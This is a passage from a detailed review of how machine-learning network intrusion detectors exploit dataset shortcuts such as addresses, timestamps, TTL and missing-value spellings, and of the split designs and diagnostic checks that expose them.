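The corrected recipe also removes duplicate rows and replaces long text, such as injected commands, with general properties like its length. Galal did not test every change separately, so the missing values may not account for the whole drop. But only 0.52% of the rows were duplicates, and the perfect single-column scores don't depend on this comparison.

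It is unclear how many published results the fault affects. Galal cites a study that used one of the other leaking encodings, in which a model reportedly made no mistakes on 30,440 test rows, but could not establish the cause without the study's list of columns. Studies that left out the four columns, or worked from the raw packets, would have avoided this leak.

Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, describe a similar accident in their own work on encrypted traffic. In an early version of their data, 11,985 rows had a protocol number of 0, and 99.9% of those rows belonged to one class. Only one of their scripts wrote a zero when it failed to read the field, so the column recorded which script had processed the traffic.

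### After the leak: AgriEdge

Galal also rebuilt the dataset from the separate device and attack recordings, reading every file the same way. The result, AgriEdge, has 1,276,122 rows from 14 kinds of attack and five farm devices. Four of the devices are sensors, and the fifth uses Modbus, an industrial protocol for controlling equipment such as irrigation pumps. None of the seven columns in the original recipe now separates more than 2.88% of the rows.

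On a random split, four classifiers still had a balanced accuracy of 0.9988. Balanced accuracy averages the share of attacks and the share of benign traffic that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. So AgriEdge is easier than the corrected version of the original, at least for the better classifiers. Checking columns one at a time can't rule out a shortcut that combines several columns.

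Galal then held out each device in turn. He trained the classifiers on the other four devices' normal traffic and 80% of the attack traffic, then tested them on the held-out device's normal traffic and the remaining 20% of the attack traffic. These are the balanced accuracies for three of the devices; the results for water level and pH were similar to those for soil moisture.

| Classifier | Soil moisture held out | Temperature and humidity held out | Modbus held out |
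|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.9997 | 0.9121 | 0.8164 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.9997 | 0.9385 | 0.7464 |
| Decision tree | 0.9997 | 0.9161 | 0.6793 |
| Random forest | 0.9997 | 0.9118 | 0.5083 |
| Logistic regression | 0.9880 | 0.9106 | 0.4877 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.6153 | 0.6022 | 0.8068 |

Most of the classifiers performed well on an unfamiliar sensor but poorly on Modbus. The random forest's macro-F1 on the Modbus test was 0.31. This score and its balanced accuracy are consistent with a detector that caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged about 98% of the harmless Modbus traffic. The random forest seems to have learned what the four sensors' traffic looked like and classified anything else as an attack.

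Galal concludes that detectors transfer between sensors but not from sensors to control equipment. However, the data include only one control device and each test was run once, so the failure to transfer could equally be due to this particular Modbus recording.

### Traces of the session in encrypted traffic

Research on encrypted traffic has had the same problem. Its classifiers try to identify an application or malware family without reading packet contents, so they rely on headers, sizes and timing. According to *ProtoTab* (2026), the accuracy of representative classifiers fell by more than 20 percentage points when recent reassessments removed identifying fields and stopped packets from one flow appearing in both training and test data.

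Some header fields can reveal when traffic was recorded even after the timestamp column is removed. Wang and colleagues explain that TCP numbers the bytes it sends, starting from a large number that typically depends on when the connection opened. The full sequence number may therefore help identify the recording session. The difference between two successive numbers is safer because it shows only how much data a packet carried.

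Wang and colleagues used Surfshark VPN traffic to test NetMamba, a neural network already trained on other network traffic. Blanking the addresses and ports lowered its accuracy from 96.2% to 94.1%. Blanking the sequence and acknowledgement numbers instead lowered it to 85.7%, and replacing them with differences lowered it to 87.0%. A decision tree lost less than 1.5 points in either case. On one malware dataset, both classifiers improved slightly without the sequence and acknowledgement numbers.

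Packet sizes and timing can also help a model identify the session a flow came from. Sharma and colleagues gave their model only packet sizes, directions, gaps between packets and totals for each flow, without addresses, ports or timestamps. One of their datasets contains 75 recordings, each of a single application. The model's macro-F1 was 0.992 on a random split and 0.567 when they did not split any recording between training and test data. Part of that drop has another cause. Some applications have only one or two recordings, so keeping recordings whole could leave those applications out of the training data altogether.

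### Machines as nodes in a graph

A graph neural network can use an address even if no address appears among its features, because each IP address becomes a node in the graph. Replacing 172.16.0.1 with "node 7" hides the address, but all of that machine's flows still connect to the same node.

Models that follow a network over time can also keep a memory for each node and update it after every connection. *NetVAD* (Fürst, Levi and Steindl, 2026) discusses one such model, TGN-SVDD, which learns from benign traffic and flags departures from it. In CIC-IDS2017, the attackers' addresses first appear in the test data, so the attacker is a node with no history, and a detector can flag it for being new. The developers of TGN-SVDD recognised this risk and added events involving the attacker's node to the benign training data.

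Features that summarise earlier traffic from the same address, like those in the Wazuh study, raise a similar problem, and D’hooge and colleagues advise against using them.

### What detectors without identifiers achieve

Fürst and colleagues designed NetVAD to work without IP addresses, ports, timestamps or packet contents. It uses netFound, a large model that learned general patterns from unlabelled traffic, to describe each flow. A second network learns to compress and reconstruct the descriptions of benign flows. NetVAD raises an alarm when this network reconstructs a flow's description badly.

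NetVAD trains only on benign traffic, but Fürst and colleagues set its alarm threshold using labelled flows, 1,287 benign and 2,000 attack. They aimed for false alarms on no more than 5% of benign flows. At a 5% rate, NetVAD would raise 50,000 false alarms a day on a network with a million benign flows a day.

On ToN-IoT, NetVAD had a macro-F1 of 95.9%. It flagged 99.9% of the flows labelled XSS and 80.0% of those labelled denial of service. The XSS figure needs some caution because ToN-IoT mislabels some ordinary DNS requests as XSS. Unless data preparation removed these requests, NetVAD must have flagged nearly all of them.

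NetVAD's macro-F1 was only 47.6% on IoT-23, a collection of recordings of malware on IoT devices. It detected 99.5% of the traffic from the Okiru botnet but just 3.4% of the port scans. Each scan flow was a single packet, which is easy to reconstruct and looks harmless on its own. A scan is recognizable because one machine tries many ports or many other machines, and a detector that processes one flow at a time without ports or addresses cannot detect that pattern. Fürst and colleagues plan to extend NetVAD to analyze groups of flows.

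### When a port or an hour is real evidence

The port-scan result is a good reason not to delete every identifier. Mahoney and Chan accept a destination port as evidence of a scan, and a destination address as evidence of a sweep across many machines. An unfamiliar source address can be suspicious when someone logs in to a private service, but not when someone visits a public website, where new visitors are normal.

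They tested this distinction with LERAD, a detector of their own that flags unusual values. They allowed 100 false alarms and recorded which feature contributed most to each detection:

| Main feature | Attacks found, original data | Attacks found, real traffic added |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | 26 | 0 |
| Destination port | 14 | 11 |

The destination port remained useful in realistic traffic, but the source address did not, even for the eight attacks where Mahoney and Chan considered it reasonable evidence. A new address was no longer unusual, because their real recordings contained 24,924 outside addresses, compared with 29 in the simulation.

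D'hooge and colleagues would still delete the destination port. The port would be useless to a classifier if a dataset's makers gave every port the same mix of attack and benign traffic, and it would become a shortcut if the mix varied. This is a sound reason to distrust the port in existing datasets, but it is less convincing for a working network, where some services really receive more attacks than others and a detector can learn the local pattern.

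Time of day can be useful for the same reason. On a network where traffic follows a regular pattern, like the one in UGR'16, a burst of activity at an unusual hour may be a sign of an attack.

A reasonable test of a feature is to write down, before training, why it should differ between attacks and harmless traffic. The reason should still hold if another machine carried out the same attack on another day and a different script processed the recording. If it does, the feature is worth keeping, provided it also works on data where the machine, day and script have changed. Researchers should remove features that fail the test or convert them into a form that passes.

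| Feature | Why it might differ | What happens when the machine, day or script changes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "0" or "0.0" for a missing value | No reason connected with attacks | The difference disappears | Write all missing values the same way |
| TTL in UNSW-NB15 | Different operating systems | It changes with the system and route | Remove |
| Reply size in a web flood | The attacker chose one page | It changes with the page | Remove, or record floods against many pages |
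| TCP sequence number | It depends on when the connection opened | It changes with the session | Replace with differences |
| Destination port, for port scans | A scan tries many ports | The reason still holds | Keep as a count of different ports |
| Destination port, for SSH password guessing | The attack needs an SSH service | It holds while SSH stays on the same port | Keep if the benign traffic includes plenty of SSH logins |
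| Hour of the day | Normal activity follows a routine | It holds if the routine continues | Keep if the data cover many days and the attacks came at varied hours |

The test has to cover the dataset as well as the feature, as the count of ports shows. The count is calculated by grouping flows by source address, so it can identify the attacker's machine if that machine only sends attacks. The count is more trustworthy if the same machine also produces ordinary traffic and if a harmless program, such as an administrator's inventory tool, also contacts many ports.

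## How should training and test data be separated?

Removing features only deals with shortcuts that someone has already thought of. A well-chosen test set can also expose the others, because a detector that relies on a shortcut loses points wherever the shortcut stops working. Researchers use five main designs, and a good score means something different under each:

| Design | Shortcuts it breaks | Shortcuts it leaves intact | What a good score supports |
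|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Quirks of single flows | Addresses, dates, session traces, near-identical flows | The detector recognises more flows from the same recordings |
| Duplicates removed, then a random split | Exact copies | Addresses, dates, session traces, near-copies | It recognises flows from the same recordings that aren't exact copies |
| Capture-disjoint split | Traces of one session, such as its TCP sequence numbers | The attacker's address, the dates of an attack whose captures lie close together, quirks of the whole testbed | It recognises a new run of a known attack in the same testbed |
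| Split by time | Exact dates and times | Addresses and machines that keep their roles | It works on later traffic from the same network |
| Test on another network | The first network's addresses, dates and machines | Anything both datasets share, such as an attack tool's default settings | It works on that network too |

### Why a random split can be a test of memory

An attack tool with fixed settings repeats the same steps. Patator, for example, opens a connection, tries a password and closes the connection, thousands of times over. Many of the resulting flows differ by only a few bytes or milliseconds.

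If a test flow has one near-identical partner in the dataset, a random 80/20 split has an 80% chance of putting that partner in the training data. If the flow has five such partners, the chance that at least one is in the training data is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. A program that stored the training flows and copied the label of the closest match would almost always be right, without learning any general rule about attacks. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own random splits and recommends separating the data by host or session.

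Removing duplicates is the simplest remedy, but researchers have to drop the timestamps first because otherwise hardly any two rows match. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, did this with a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, then split the remaining 1,790,909 flows at random. A random forest still reached 99.997% accuracy, with about 11 mistakes on some 358,000 test flows, so exact copies were evidently not needed for a near-perfect score. But two flows count as different if their durations differ by a microsecond, so most of the repetition may have remained.

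A nearest-match lookup had an accuracy of 1.00 on a sample of 420 of Zhang's test flows, which is consistent with memorisation. However, a decision tree four levels deep was 99.3% accurate, and a tree that small can't memorise individual flows. The attacks are therefore also easy to separate with a few thresholds, but the random split can't show whether those thresholds reflect properties of the attacks or of the testbed.

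Test data can also leak into training when a detector reads sequences of flows. If each window holds 20 flows and starts one flow after the previous window, neighbouring windows share 19 flows. In *ST-GAT*, Parkar, Pandey and colleagues (2026) avoid this overlap by starting each window where the last one ended. They also fit their preprocessing to the training data alone, and call the method leakage-free. Neither step by itself prevents windows from the same attack run from appearing in both the training and test data.

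### Holding out whole attack runs

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos trained on all attack runs but one, tested on the run left out, and repeated this for every run. The datasets do not number their runs, so some of the held-out groups are whole days.

On a random 70/30 split of CIC-IDS2017, a random forest distinguished attacks from benign traffic with an F1 of 0.997. With whole runs held out, the best F1 of any model was 0.596.

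The loss of memorisation probably explains only part of that drop. Campos also limited the depth of the trees and discarded some benign training data in the stricter test. A larger problem is that CIC-IDS2017 has only one run of most attacks. Campos merged related attacks so that each class had at least two runs. As a result, a model tested on SSH password guessing had seen only FTP password guessing in that class, and vice versa. These test flows came from an unfamiliar attack as well as an unfamiliar session, and a model that had to name the attack classified 0.5% of them correctly.

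On the corrected Liu release, the best F1 in the same test was 0.949. Campos credits the cleaner data, but the corrections probably also gave the models a port scan to train on. Campos had merged port scans with Infiltration, and in the original files only 36 of the merged class's 158,840 flows come from the infiltration. A model tested on the port scan therefore had only those 36 flows from which to learn the class, and the model that had to name the attack detected none of the class. The corrected class has 230,869 flows and three runs. Most of the extra flows are probably from the Thursday afternoon scan, which the original files label benign, so a model could learn from one port scan and recognise another.

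If a shortcut is present in every recording, a model can still use it on a held-out recording. UNSW-NB15 has all nine attack classes in each of the four groups that Campos used, and a random forest kept a balanced accuracy of 99.3% with one group held out. That accuracy may reflect attack behaviour, but the TTL and protocol differences that Flood and colleagues found in this dataset would also carry over from group to group. Attack dates also carried over between the captures that Roy and Minu held out.

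### Transformers and padding on CIC-IDS2017

Some researchers keep each conversation whole instead of each attack run. Moczkodan and Ragab (2026) did this in *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?*, which compares nine models, including transformers (neural networks that weigh every item in a sequence against every other). They removed addresses, ports and times from the features and grouped the flows of CIC-IDS2017 by five-tuple. The sequence models received up to 20 consecutive flows from one group and had to predict the label of the last one.

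About 73% of these sequences had fewer than 20 flows. Many probably consisted of a connection and its TCP appendix, the fragment that CICFlowMeter wrongly split off. The usual way to fill the gap is to repeat the last flow, but the number of copies then reveals how long the conversation was. Moczkodan and Ragab also tried filling the gap with zeros that the network was set to ignore. These are the macro-F1 scores for three of the models:

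| Model | Random split, last flow repeated | Random split, zeros | Grouped split, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| LSTM, an older sequence network | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Random forest, last real flow only | 0.77 | Not applicable | 0.78 |

The transformer's score fell by 0.24 when only the padding changed, and did not fall further when the split changed too. It had depended on the repeated flows, and there is little sign that it had memorised particular conversations.

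Its false-alarm rate rose from 0.04% on the random split to 2.7% on the grouped split, or from 45 to roughly 3,000 false alarms among about 112,000 benign test windows. The padding and the split changed together, so this comparison can't show how much either contributed. The same limitation applies to botnet traffic, where the recall of three simpler sequence models fell from 0.80 to 0.22. The random forest, which the padding did not affect, found more of the botnet traffic under the grouped split than under the random one.

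The steady scores of the random forest and the LSTM are weak evidence that they would recognise a new attack. Each Patator password guess normally uses a new source port, so it counts as a new conversation. Guesses made in the same hour by the same machine with the same settings therefore still end up in both the training and test data.

### Splitting by time

Splitting data by time imitates deployment, where a detector always meets traffic later than its training data, but the attack schedule of CIC-IDS2017 makes this split unsuitable. Password guessing took place on Tuesday, denial of service on Wednesday, web attacks and infiltration on Thursday, and the botnet, port scan and DDoS attacks on Friday. A detector trained on Monday to Thursday and tested on Friday would face three attacks it had never seen and none that it had learned.

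When Moczkodan and Ragab trained on the first 80% of the flows, only two of their 13 classes remained in the test data. Every model had a macro-F1 of about 0.5, close to the score from labelling every flow benign. Dividing each attack into an early and a late part keeps all the classes, but Zhang points out that each attack lasted between 20 minutes and seven hours, which leaves little time for anything to change.

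*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable*, a June 2026 preprint, compares both kinds of time split on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Three classifiers had a macro-F1 of 0.79 to 0.82 on a random split, and about the same when they trained on the earliest 60% of each class. When they trained on the earliest 60% of the whole dataset, macro-F1 fell to about 0.02. Seven attack families were missing from that training data, and the classifiers recognised none of them. The random forest flagged only 0.11% of benign flows, so its mistakes were mainly missed attacks.

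According to the preprint, unseen attacks caused the collapse and gradual change did little harm. The first conclusion is well supported, but the evidence for the second is weaker. The early and late parts of an attack usually share a tool and its settings, so a classifier that had learned those would do well on both parts.

The author also trained a model on shuffled labels, found that it scored no better than chance, and took this as confirmation that nothing had leaked. But shuffling breaks every link between the data and the labels, including the link between a machine and its label, so even a detector that relied entirely on the attacker's address would score no better than chance.

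Long recordings allow a more useful split, with training on earlier traffic and testing on later traffic. In *Toward a Reliable Evaluation of Machine Learning Schemes for Network-Based Intrusion Detection*, Viegas, Santin and Tedeschi (2023) trained a random forest on one month of traffic from a link between Japan and the United States, then tested it on traffic from the following years. Its recall fell by 20% after one month and by half after five months. The labels came from a combination of anomaly detectors, so some of the decline could reflect changes in what those detectors picked up.

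### Testing on another network

Campos also trained models on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and the other way round. The two datasets come from different networks but use largely the same attack tools. These are the results for the random forest:

| Trained on | Tested on | Recall | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.683 | 0.897 | 0.776 | 0.787 |
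| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | CIC-IDS2017 | 0.401 | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.658 |

Both F1 scores are far below the 0.997 from the random split, but the random split is a poor baseline. When Campos trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and held out whole runs, the random forest's best balanced accuracy was 0.790, almost the same as the 0.787 it reached after training on the other network's 2017 data. One likely reason is that the 2017 data contained many of the tools used in 2018, while holding out a run often removed its tool from the training data.

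Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, found a much larger loss in performance between UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They used versions of the datasets with identical feature columns and sampled equal numbers of attack and benign flows. XGBoost had an F1 of at least 0.97 when trained and tested on the same dataset. Its F1 was 0.81 when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and 0.07 when trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested on UNSW-NB15.

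The 0.81 depended on which features they removed. All three rows below are for training on UNSW-NB15:

| Features removed | F1 on UNSW-NB15 | F1 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|
| TTL | 0.997 | 0.049 |
| TTL and packet lengths | 0.997 | 0.028 |
| TTL, packet lengths, server's TCP flags and window sizes | 0.997 | 0.812 |

None of this was visible in the score on the training network. The jump in the last row is good evidence that features tied to the testbed had caused much of the loss. Atif and Ali think the leak was spread across many features, but they did not try removing only the flags and window sizes, and window size is a known proxy for the operating system. They also chose the final feature set by its score on the second network, so that network was no longer an unseen test and 0.81 is probably too high. A third network would give a fairer figure.

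### Why a transfer loss does not prove a shortcut

Two datasets differ in much more than addresses and dates, and any of the differences can lower a score.

The attacks may differ between datasets. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 consists largely of floods and password guessing, while UNSW-NB15 has quieter attacks that exploit software flaws. Atif and Ali suggest that a model trained on floods learned to detect high traffic volume and so missed nearly all the attacks in UNSW-NB15. That would be a real limitation, but the model would have learned a property of the attacks rather than of the testbed. Transfer also succeeds in some cases. In *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), a detector trained on ToN-IoT missed most attacks from other networks but identified botnet traffic with an F1 of 82%, although its training data contained no botnet traffic.

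The datasets' features may not match either. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested transfer between UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT using only the seven features they had in common, so the models had fewer features than in the single-dataset tests. Even two datasets from the same institute can be hard to align. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* found 24 matching column names in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CIC-DDoS2019, and 45 matching columns after pairing those with different names but the same meaning.

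Class balance affects F1 even if a detector's error rates stay the same. Attacks make up 58% of the flows in Campos's version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 but only 20% in CIC-IDS2017, so a program that flagged every flow would have an F1 of 0.73 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 0.33 on CIC-IDS2017. If the forest trained on CIC-IDS2017 had kept its error rates on a test set with 20% attacks, its F1 would have been about 0.64 instead of 0.776. Class balance therefore accounts for roughly two fifths of the gap between the two directions.

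Normal traffic can change too, and then a detector may simply have the wrong alarm threshold. The June preprint trained a random forest on benign and DDoS flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested it on two days of CIC-DDoS2019. The forest's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing, was −0.043 on one day and −0.078 on the other. Of the 45 shared features, 36 had shifted severely, and the share of benign flows had fallen from 38% to 3%.

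The author then used a small labelled sample from each day to adjust the forest's probabilities, without retraining its trees. On one day the score never rose above 0.26, but on the other it reached 0.71. On that second day, the forest had already been ranking attacks above benign flows fairly well, and only its decision threshold was wrong. The original score of −0.078 could easily have been mistaken for proof that the forest had learned nothing useful.

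A transfer loss is more informative if researchers also measure the suspected shortcut in both datasets. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained small classifiers on Edge-IIoTset and tested them on two other industrial and IoT datasets. They grouped port numbers into four broad categories to stop the classifiers memorising them, but the two best classifiers still relied mostly on these categories. The most influential category was 96 times as common in Edge-IIoTset's attacks as in one target dataset's attacks, and 435 times as common as in the other's, so a rule based on it could hardly have worked on either target. But the datasets also differed in other ways. One had no TCP flags, so Hakim and colleagues filled those columns with zeros.

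### Replaying one attack from a new address

To isolate the shortcut, researchers would have to change only the address or the time. Viegas and colleagues varied other factors this way in a controlled testbed. New content on a familiar service made little difference to a random forest. New services raised its false-alarm rate to 13%, and new kinds of attack raised its miss rate to 68%.

The same approach would work for addresses and times. Suppose machine A guesses passwords on a server on Monday morning while machine B does ordinary office work, and a detector trains on that recording. The team then repeats the attack with the same tool, settings and password list, changing only the attacking machine, the time, or both. In the sessions where B attacks, A does the office work. This is the recall that three idealised detectors would have:

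| Test session | Recognises machine A | Recognises Monday morning | Recognises password guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A attacks again on Monday morning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B attacks on Monday morning | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| A attacks on Thursday afternoon | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| B attacks on Thursday afternoon | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A real detector would probably fall in between, and each drop would show how much it relied on the address or the time. False alarms would also help show reliance on the address, because a detector that recognises machine A would flag A's office work whenever B attacked.

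The server, the background activity, the flow program and the proportion of attacks have to stay the same. Machine B also needs the same operating system as A and the same number of routers between it and the server, or TTL and window size will change along with the address. Once the team has measured the effect of the address alone, it can repeat the test with a different operating system to measure the effect of TTL and window size as proxies for the address.

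An easier version is to rewrite the addresses and times in the recorded packets and recalculate the flows. This leaves the attack's behaviour unchanged, but it also leaves TTL and the other traces of the machine, so it tests only the effect of the address and time themselves.

Either version needs several machines and several days. Ten thousand flows from one session share a machine, a tool and a network, so they are closer to one trial than to ten thousand. *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets* (Catillo, Pecchia and Villano, 2023) recommends varying the settings and timing of attacks and the defences of their targets. Here, those variations should be tested in separate sessions from changes to the attacker's address. If the tool's settings and the address changed together, it would be impossible to tell which had lowered the score.

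## Which checks reveal that a detector has learned a shortcut?

Replaying an attack from a new address takes several machines and several days of recording. Researchers can find many shortcuts sooner with the data and detector they already have. The quickest checks need only the table of flows and take a few minutes. Others need a trained model, and reading packets by hand takes the most work.

### Counting labels by address and hour

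A sensible start is to count the attack and benign flows for each combination of source address and hour. These are the counts for the invented network in which machine A guesses passwords, with the attack window in place of the hour:

| Source and time | Labelled attack | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A, during the window | 100 | 0 |
| Machine A, after the window | 0 | 10 |
| Other machines, at any time | 0 | 890 |

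Each row has only one kind of label, so address and time together determine the label of all 1,000 flows. A detector given both could score perfectly without learning anything about passwords, though the table can't show whether a particular detector relied on them. The time periods need to be long enough to hold many flows. With one row per second, most rows would hold a single flow, and so only one label, which would make every dataset look suspicious.

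Counting attacks by address and by hour separately can miss a shortcut that combines the two. Suppose machine A attacks in the morning and does office work in the afternoon, machine B does the reverse, and each sends 100 flows per half-day. Half of each machine's flows are attacks, and so are half of the flows in each half-day. Neither address nor time alone predicts the label, but together they give the right label for all 400 flows.

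If most machines send both attack and benign traffic at all hours, a detector is less likely to have learned address or time as a shortcut. But counts of traffic by machine and hour can't reveal other shortcuts, such as the two spellings of zero in Edge-IIoTset.

### Measuring how much each column reveals

The same idea applies to every other column. Galal calls a value in a column pure if it occurs with only one label, and defines the column's separation rate as the share of rows that hold a pure value. A rate of 100% means the column's values fully determine the labels. The two spellings of zero show up only if the columns are read as text.

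A separation rate of 100% can also be meaningless, since a column with a different value in every row always has one. Mutual information has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore use an adjusted version:

AMI(X, Y) = (I(X; Y) − E) ÷ (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E)

I is the mutual information between column X and label Y, H is the entropy of each (its uncertainty in bits), and E is the mutual information that randomly shuffled labels would give on average. A score of 0 means that the column and the label match no better than chance, and 1 means that they match perfectly.

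Here are the measures for three columns of the invented data, one of them a random serial number that is different for every flow:

| Column | Separation rate | Mutual information | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 100% | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| Sent by machine A, yes or no | 89% | 0.42 bits | 0.84 |
| Contains a password guess, yes or no | 0% | 0.19 bits | 0.40 |

After the adjustment, the serial number no longer looks suspicious, and the address still ranks highest. The separation rate is less reliable here because it counts the 890 flows from other machines but none of machine A's 110, ten of which are labelled benign. Galal's corrected recipe drops columns with a rate above 99.9% by default, so it would keep the address column.

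The measures can disagree on real data too. In the smaller Edge-IIoTset file, three columns about web requests have separation rates of 19% to 40%, because they also contain the two spellings of zero. A decision tree given any one of them is 84.6% accurate, but 84.6% of the rows are attacks, so it does no better than calling every row an attack. The fault therefore shows up in the separation rate but not in the accuracy. In the larger file, three columns that predict every label correctly have a normalised mutual information of only 0.89, because they contain extra values that add to their entropy. A cut-off of 0.9 would have missed all three.

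Wang and colleagues rank the columns by adjusted mutual information and inspect the top ones, where they expect any shortcut to appear. This check would miss the shortcut in the example of machines A and B, because both columns would score about zero. A high rank doesn't prove that a column is a shortcut either. Galal accepts that a genuine sign of an attack could be pure, and so adds a stricter test of whether the spelling of a missing value predicts the label, a link that no attack could explain.

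### Training on one feature at a time

Flood and colleagues turn the search for a suspiciously strong feature into a single score for each class of attack, which they call HDF, for "highly dependent features":

HDF(C) = maximum over all features i of F1(Fᵢ)

HDF is the highest F1 that a random forest reaches when it separates attack class C from benign traffic using a single feature Fᵢ. In the invented data, the address alone gives an F1 of 0.952 and the password guess gives 0.706, so HDF is 0.952 and comes from the address. In the version where every connection from machine A carries a guess and every label is right, both features give 1.00, so HDF can't be used to distinguish the shortcut (the address) from the attack (the password guess).

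In nine of the twelve CIC-IDS2017 classes large enough to measure, some feature on its own reached an F1 of at least 0.96. Flood and colleagues found little connection between these features and what the attacks do. They also ran the test on datasets from outside network security, most of them real, and the scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.98. One of the thyroid datasets scored 0.92. A hormone measurement may well predict thyroid disease that accurately, so a high score is a reason to examine a feature, not to delete it automatically.

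The score also depends on which benign traffic the attack is compared with. CTU-13 has a small set of flows labelled "normal" and a much larger, unsorted background. For the control traffic of the Murlo botnet, HDF was 0.87 against the normal flows and 0.50 against the background. When a class has only a few attack flows to test on, the best of 80 features can also score high by chance.

Removing suspected shortcuts can change a study's conclusion. Flood and colleagues reran a method by Singla, Bertino and Verma that adapts a detector to a new attack using only 100 examples. On the original UNSW-NB15, the method was 88.0% accurate, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary neural network. They then removed the TTL and round-trip-time features that each scored an F1 above 0.7 on their own, along with flows that looked the same in several attack classes. The method's accuracy fell to 83.5%, and the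 ordinary network reached 84.4% when they trained it for longer. Because they removed the features and the overlapping flows together, it is unclear which had given the method its advantage.

### Baselines that ought to fail

The next checks compare the detector with models that should do badly if the test is a fair one.

One check is a baseline that uses only addresses and start times, trained and tested on the same split as the detector. Decision trees suit this baseline better than a linear model, which can't isolate several attack windows. If the baseline scores about as well as the detector, the detector's score isn't evidence that it has learned anything about attacks. Vela and Pellicer's near-perfect classifier for Kitsune was similar to this baseline, using only ports, addresses and timestamps.

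A baseline that uses only addresses and times is worth running even for a detector that never receives them, because other columns may carry the same information. A high score shows that addresses and times predict the labels, so it is worth searching the detector's inputs for proxies. A low score makes these two shortcuts unlikely on the split tested, but it does not rule out others, such as page sizes or file formats.

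The other kind of baseline is a model too simple for the task, such as the naive Bayes classifier that Galal ran on Edge-IIoTset. With the original recipe, it labelled practically every row of the larger file correctly, but with the corrected recipe its macro-F1 was only 0.519. On the smaller file, naive Bayes matched the perfect accuracy of two neural networks under the original recipe. Without that comparison, the networks' accuracy might have been credited to good engineering.

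A weak model may also succeed without a shortcut, because some attacks, such as certain floods, are easy to recognise. Nor does a weak model's failure show that the data is free of shortcuts. On a random split of AgriEdge, Galal's rebuilt dataset, the weakest of six models had a balanced accuracy of only 0.69, so this check revealed no problem. But the four best models, which were almost perfect on that split, did much worse on the unfamiliar Modbus device.

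### Changing addresses and times in the test data

Altering the test data and leaving the trained model alone is more direct than ablation.

The clearest way to check whether a detector relies on addresses is to swap the attacker's address with that of an ordinary machine throughout the test data, keep every label with its flow, and run the trained detector again. If it now misses the attacks and flags the other machine's harmless traffic, it was relying on the address. This happened when Abaimov swapped two addresses in the DDS testbed. Replacing the attacker's address with one that never appeared in training is less conclusive, because a detector may respond oddly to any unfamiliar value.

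To test whether a detector relies on timestamps, evaluators can shift the whole recording by a fixed amount. The new times should fall within the period the training data cover, ideally at an hour when the training traffic was benign. Each flow must keep its original label, because a script that recalculated labels from the old schedule would mark the wrong traffic as attacks. A lower score shows that the detector used the timestamps, though this may be legitimate on a network with a regular daily routine.

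Even if neither change affects the score, the detector may recognise the machine by a proxy such as TTL or, in a graph neural network, by the machine's connections.

Wang and colleagues describe a way to randomise packets without breaking the connections between them. They choose random addresses and ports for the first packet of a session and change the later packets to match. For TCP sequence numbers and timestamps, they randomise the first value and preserve the differences. On ISCXVPN2016, where the task is to identify the kind of activity in a recording and not to detect attacks, the results were:

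| Addresses and ports | NetMamba accuracy | Decision tree accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Replaced with zeros | 83.1% | 85.9% |
| Randomised | 78.2% | 83.4% |

They attribute the larger loss from randomising to the noise it adds, so the drop from 88.5% to 78.2% can't all be due to NetMamba's reliance on addresses and ports. They also seem to have retrained the classifiers on the altered data, so the experiment is closer to an ablation than to a test of a finished detector.

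The same approach works for features other than address and time. Flood and colleagues trained a random forest to detect web password guessing in ISCX 2012, and its F1 was almost perfect. The most important features were the total bytes sent in each direction, which an attacker can change without changing the attack. Small, undirected changes to those totals quickly lowered the F1. This is good evidence that the rule is fragile, but editing a row doesn't prove that a working attack could produce the edited values. Repeating the attack with different page sizes would prove that it could.

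### Looking inside the detector

Many machine-learning programs can quickly rank features by importance. A timestamp at the top of the list is a clear warning of a shortcut, but a low rank is weaker evidence that there isn't one, because importance can be split among correlated features. In Edge-IIoTset, four columns each predict the label perfectly. A random forest may use different columns in different trees, so each column gets only part of the importance score. Another common method shuffles one column at a time and measures the loss in accuracy. It could give all four columns a score near zero, because the other three still predict the label perfectly whenever one is shuffled. Shuffling related columns together avoids this, if the researchers know which columns are related.

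Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, take another route. Their tool, Trustee, builds a small decision tree that imitates the detector and is simple enough for a person to read. It works as follows:

1. Trustee runs the detector on its training data and records the verdicts, which replace the original labels.
2. It takes a random sample and trains a decision tree on part of it to predict those verdicts.
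3. It tests the tree on the rest of the sample, finds the flows where tree and detector disagree, and adds them to the data with the detector's verdicts.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 several times, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, which is the F1 score of the tree's verdicts measured against the detector's.
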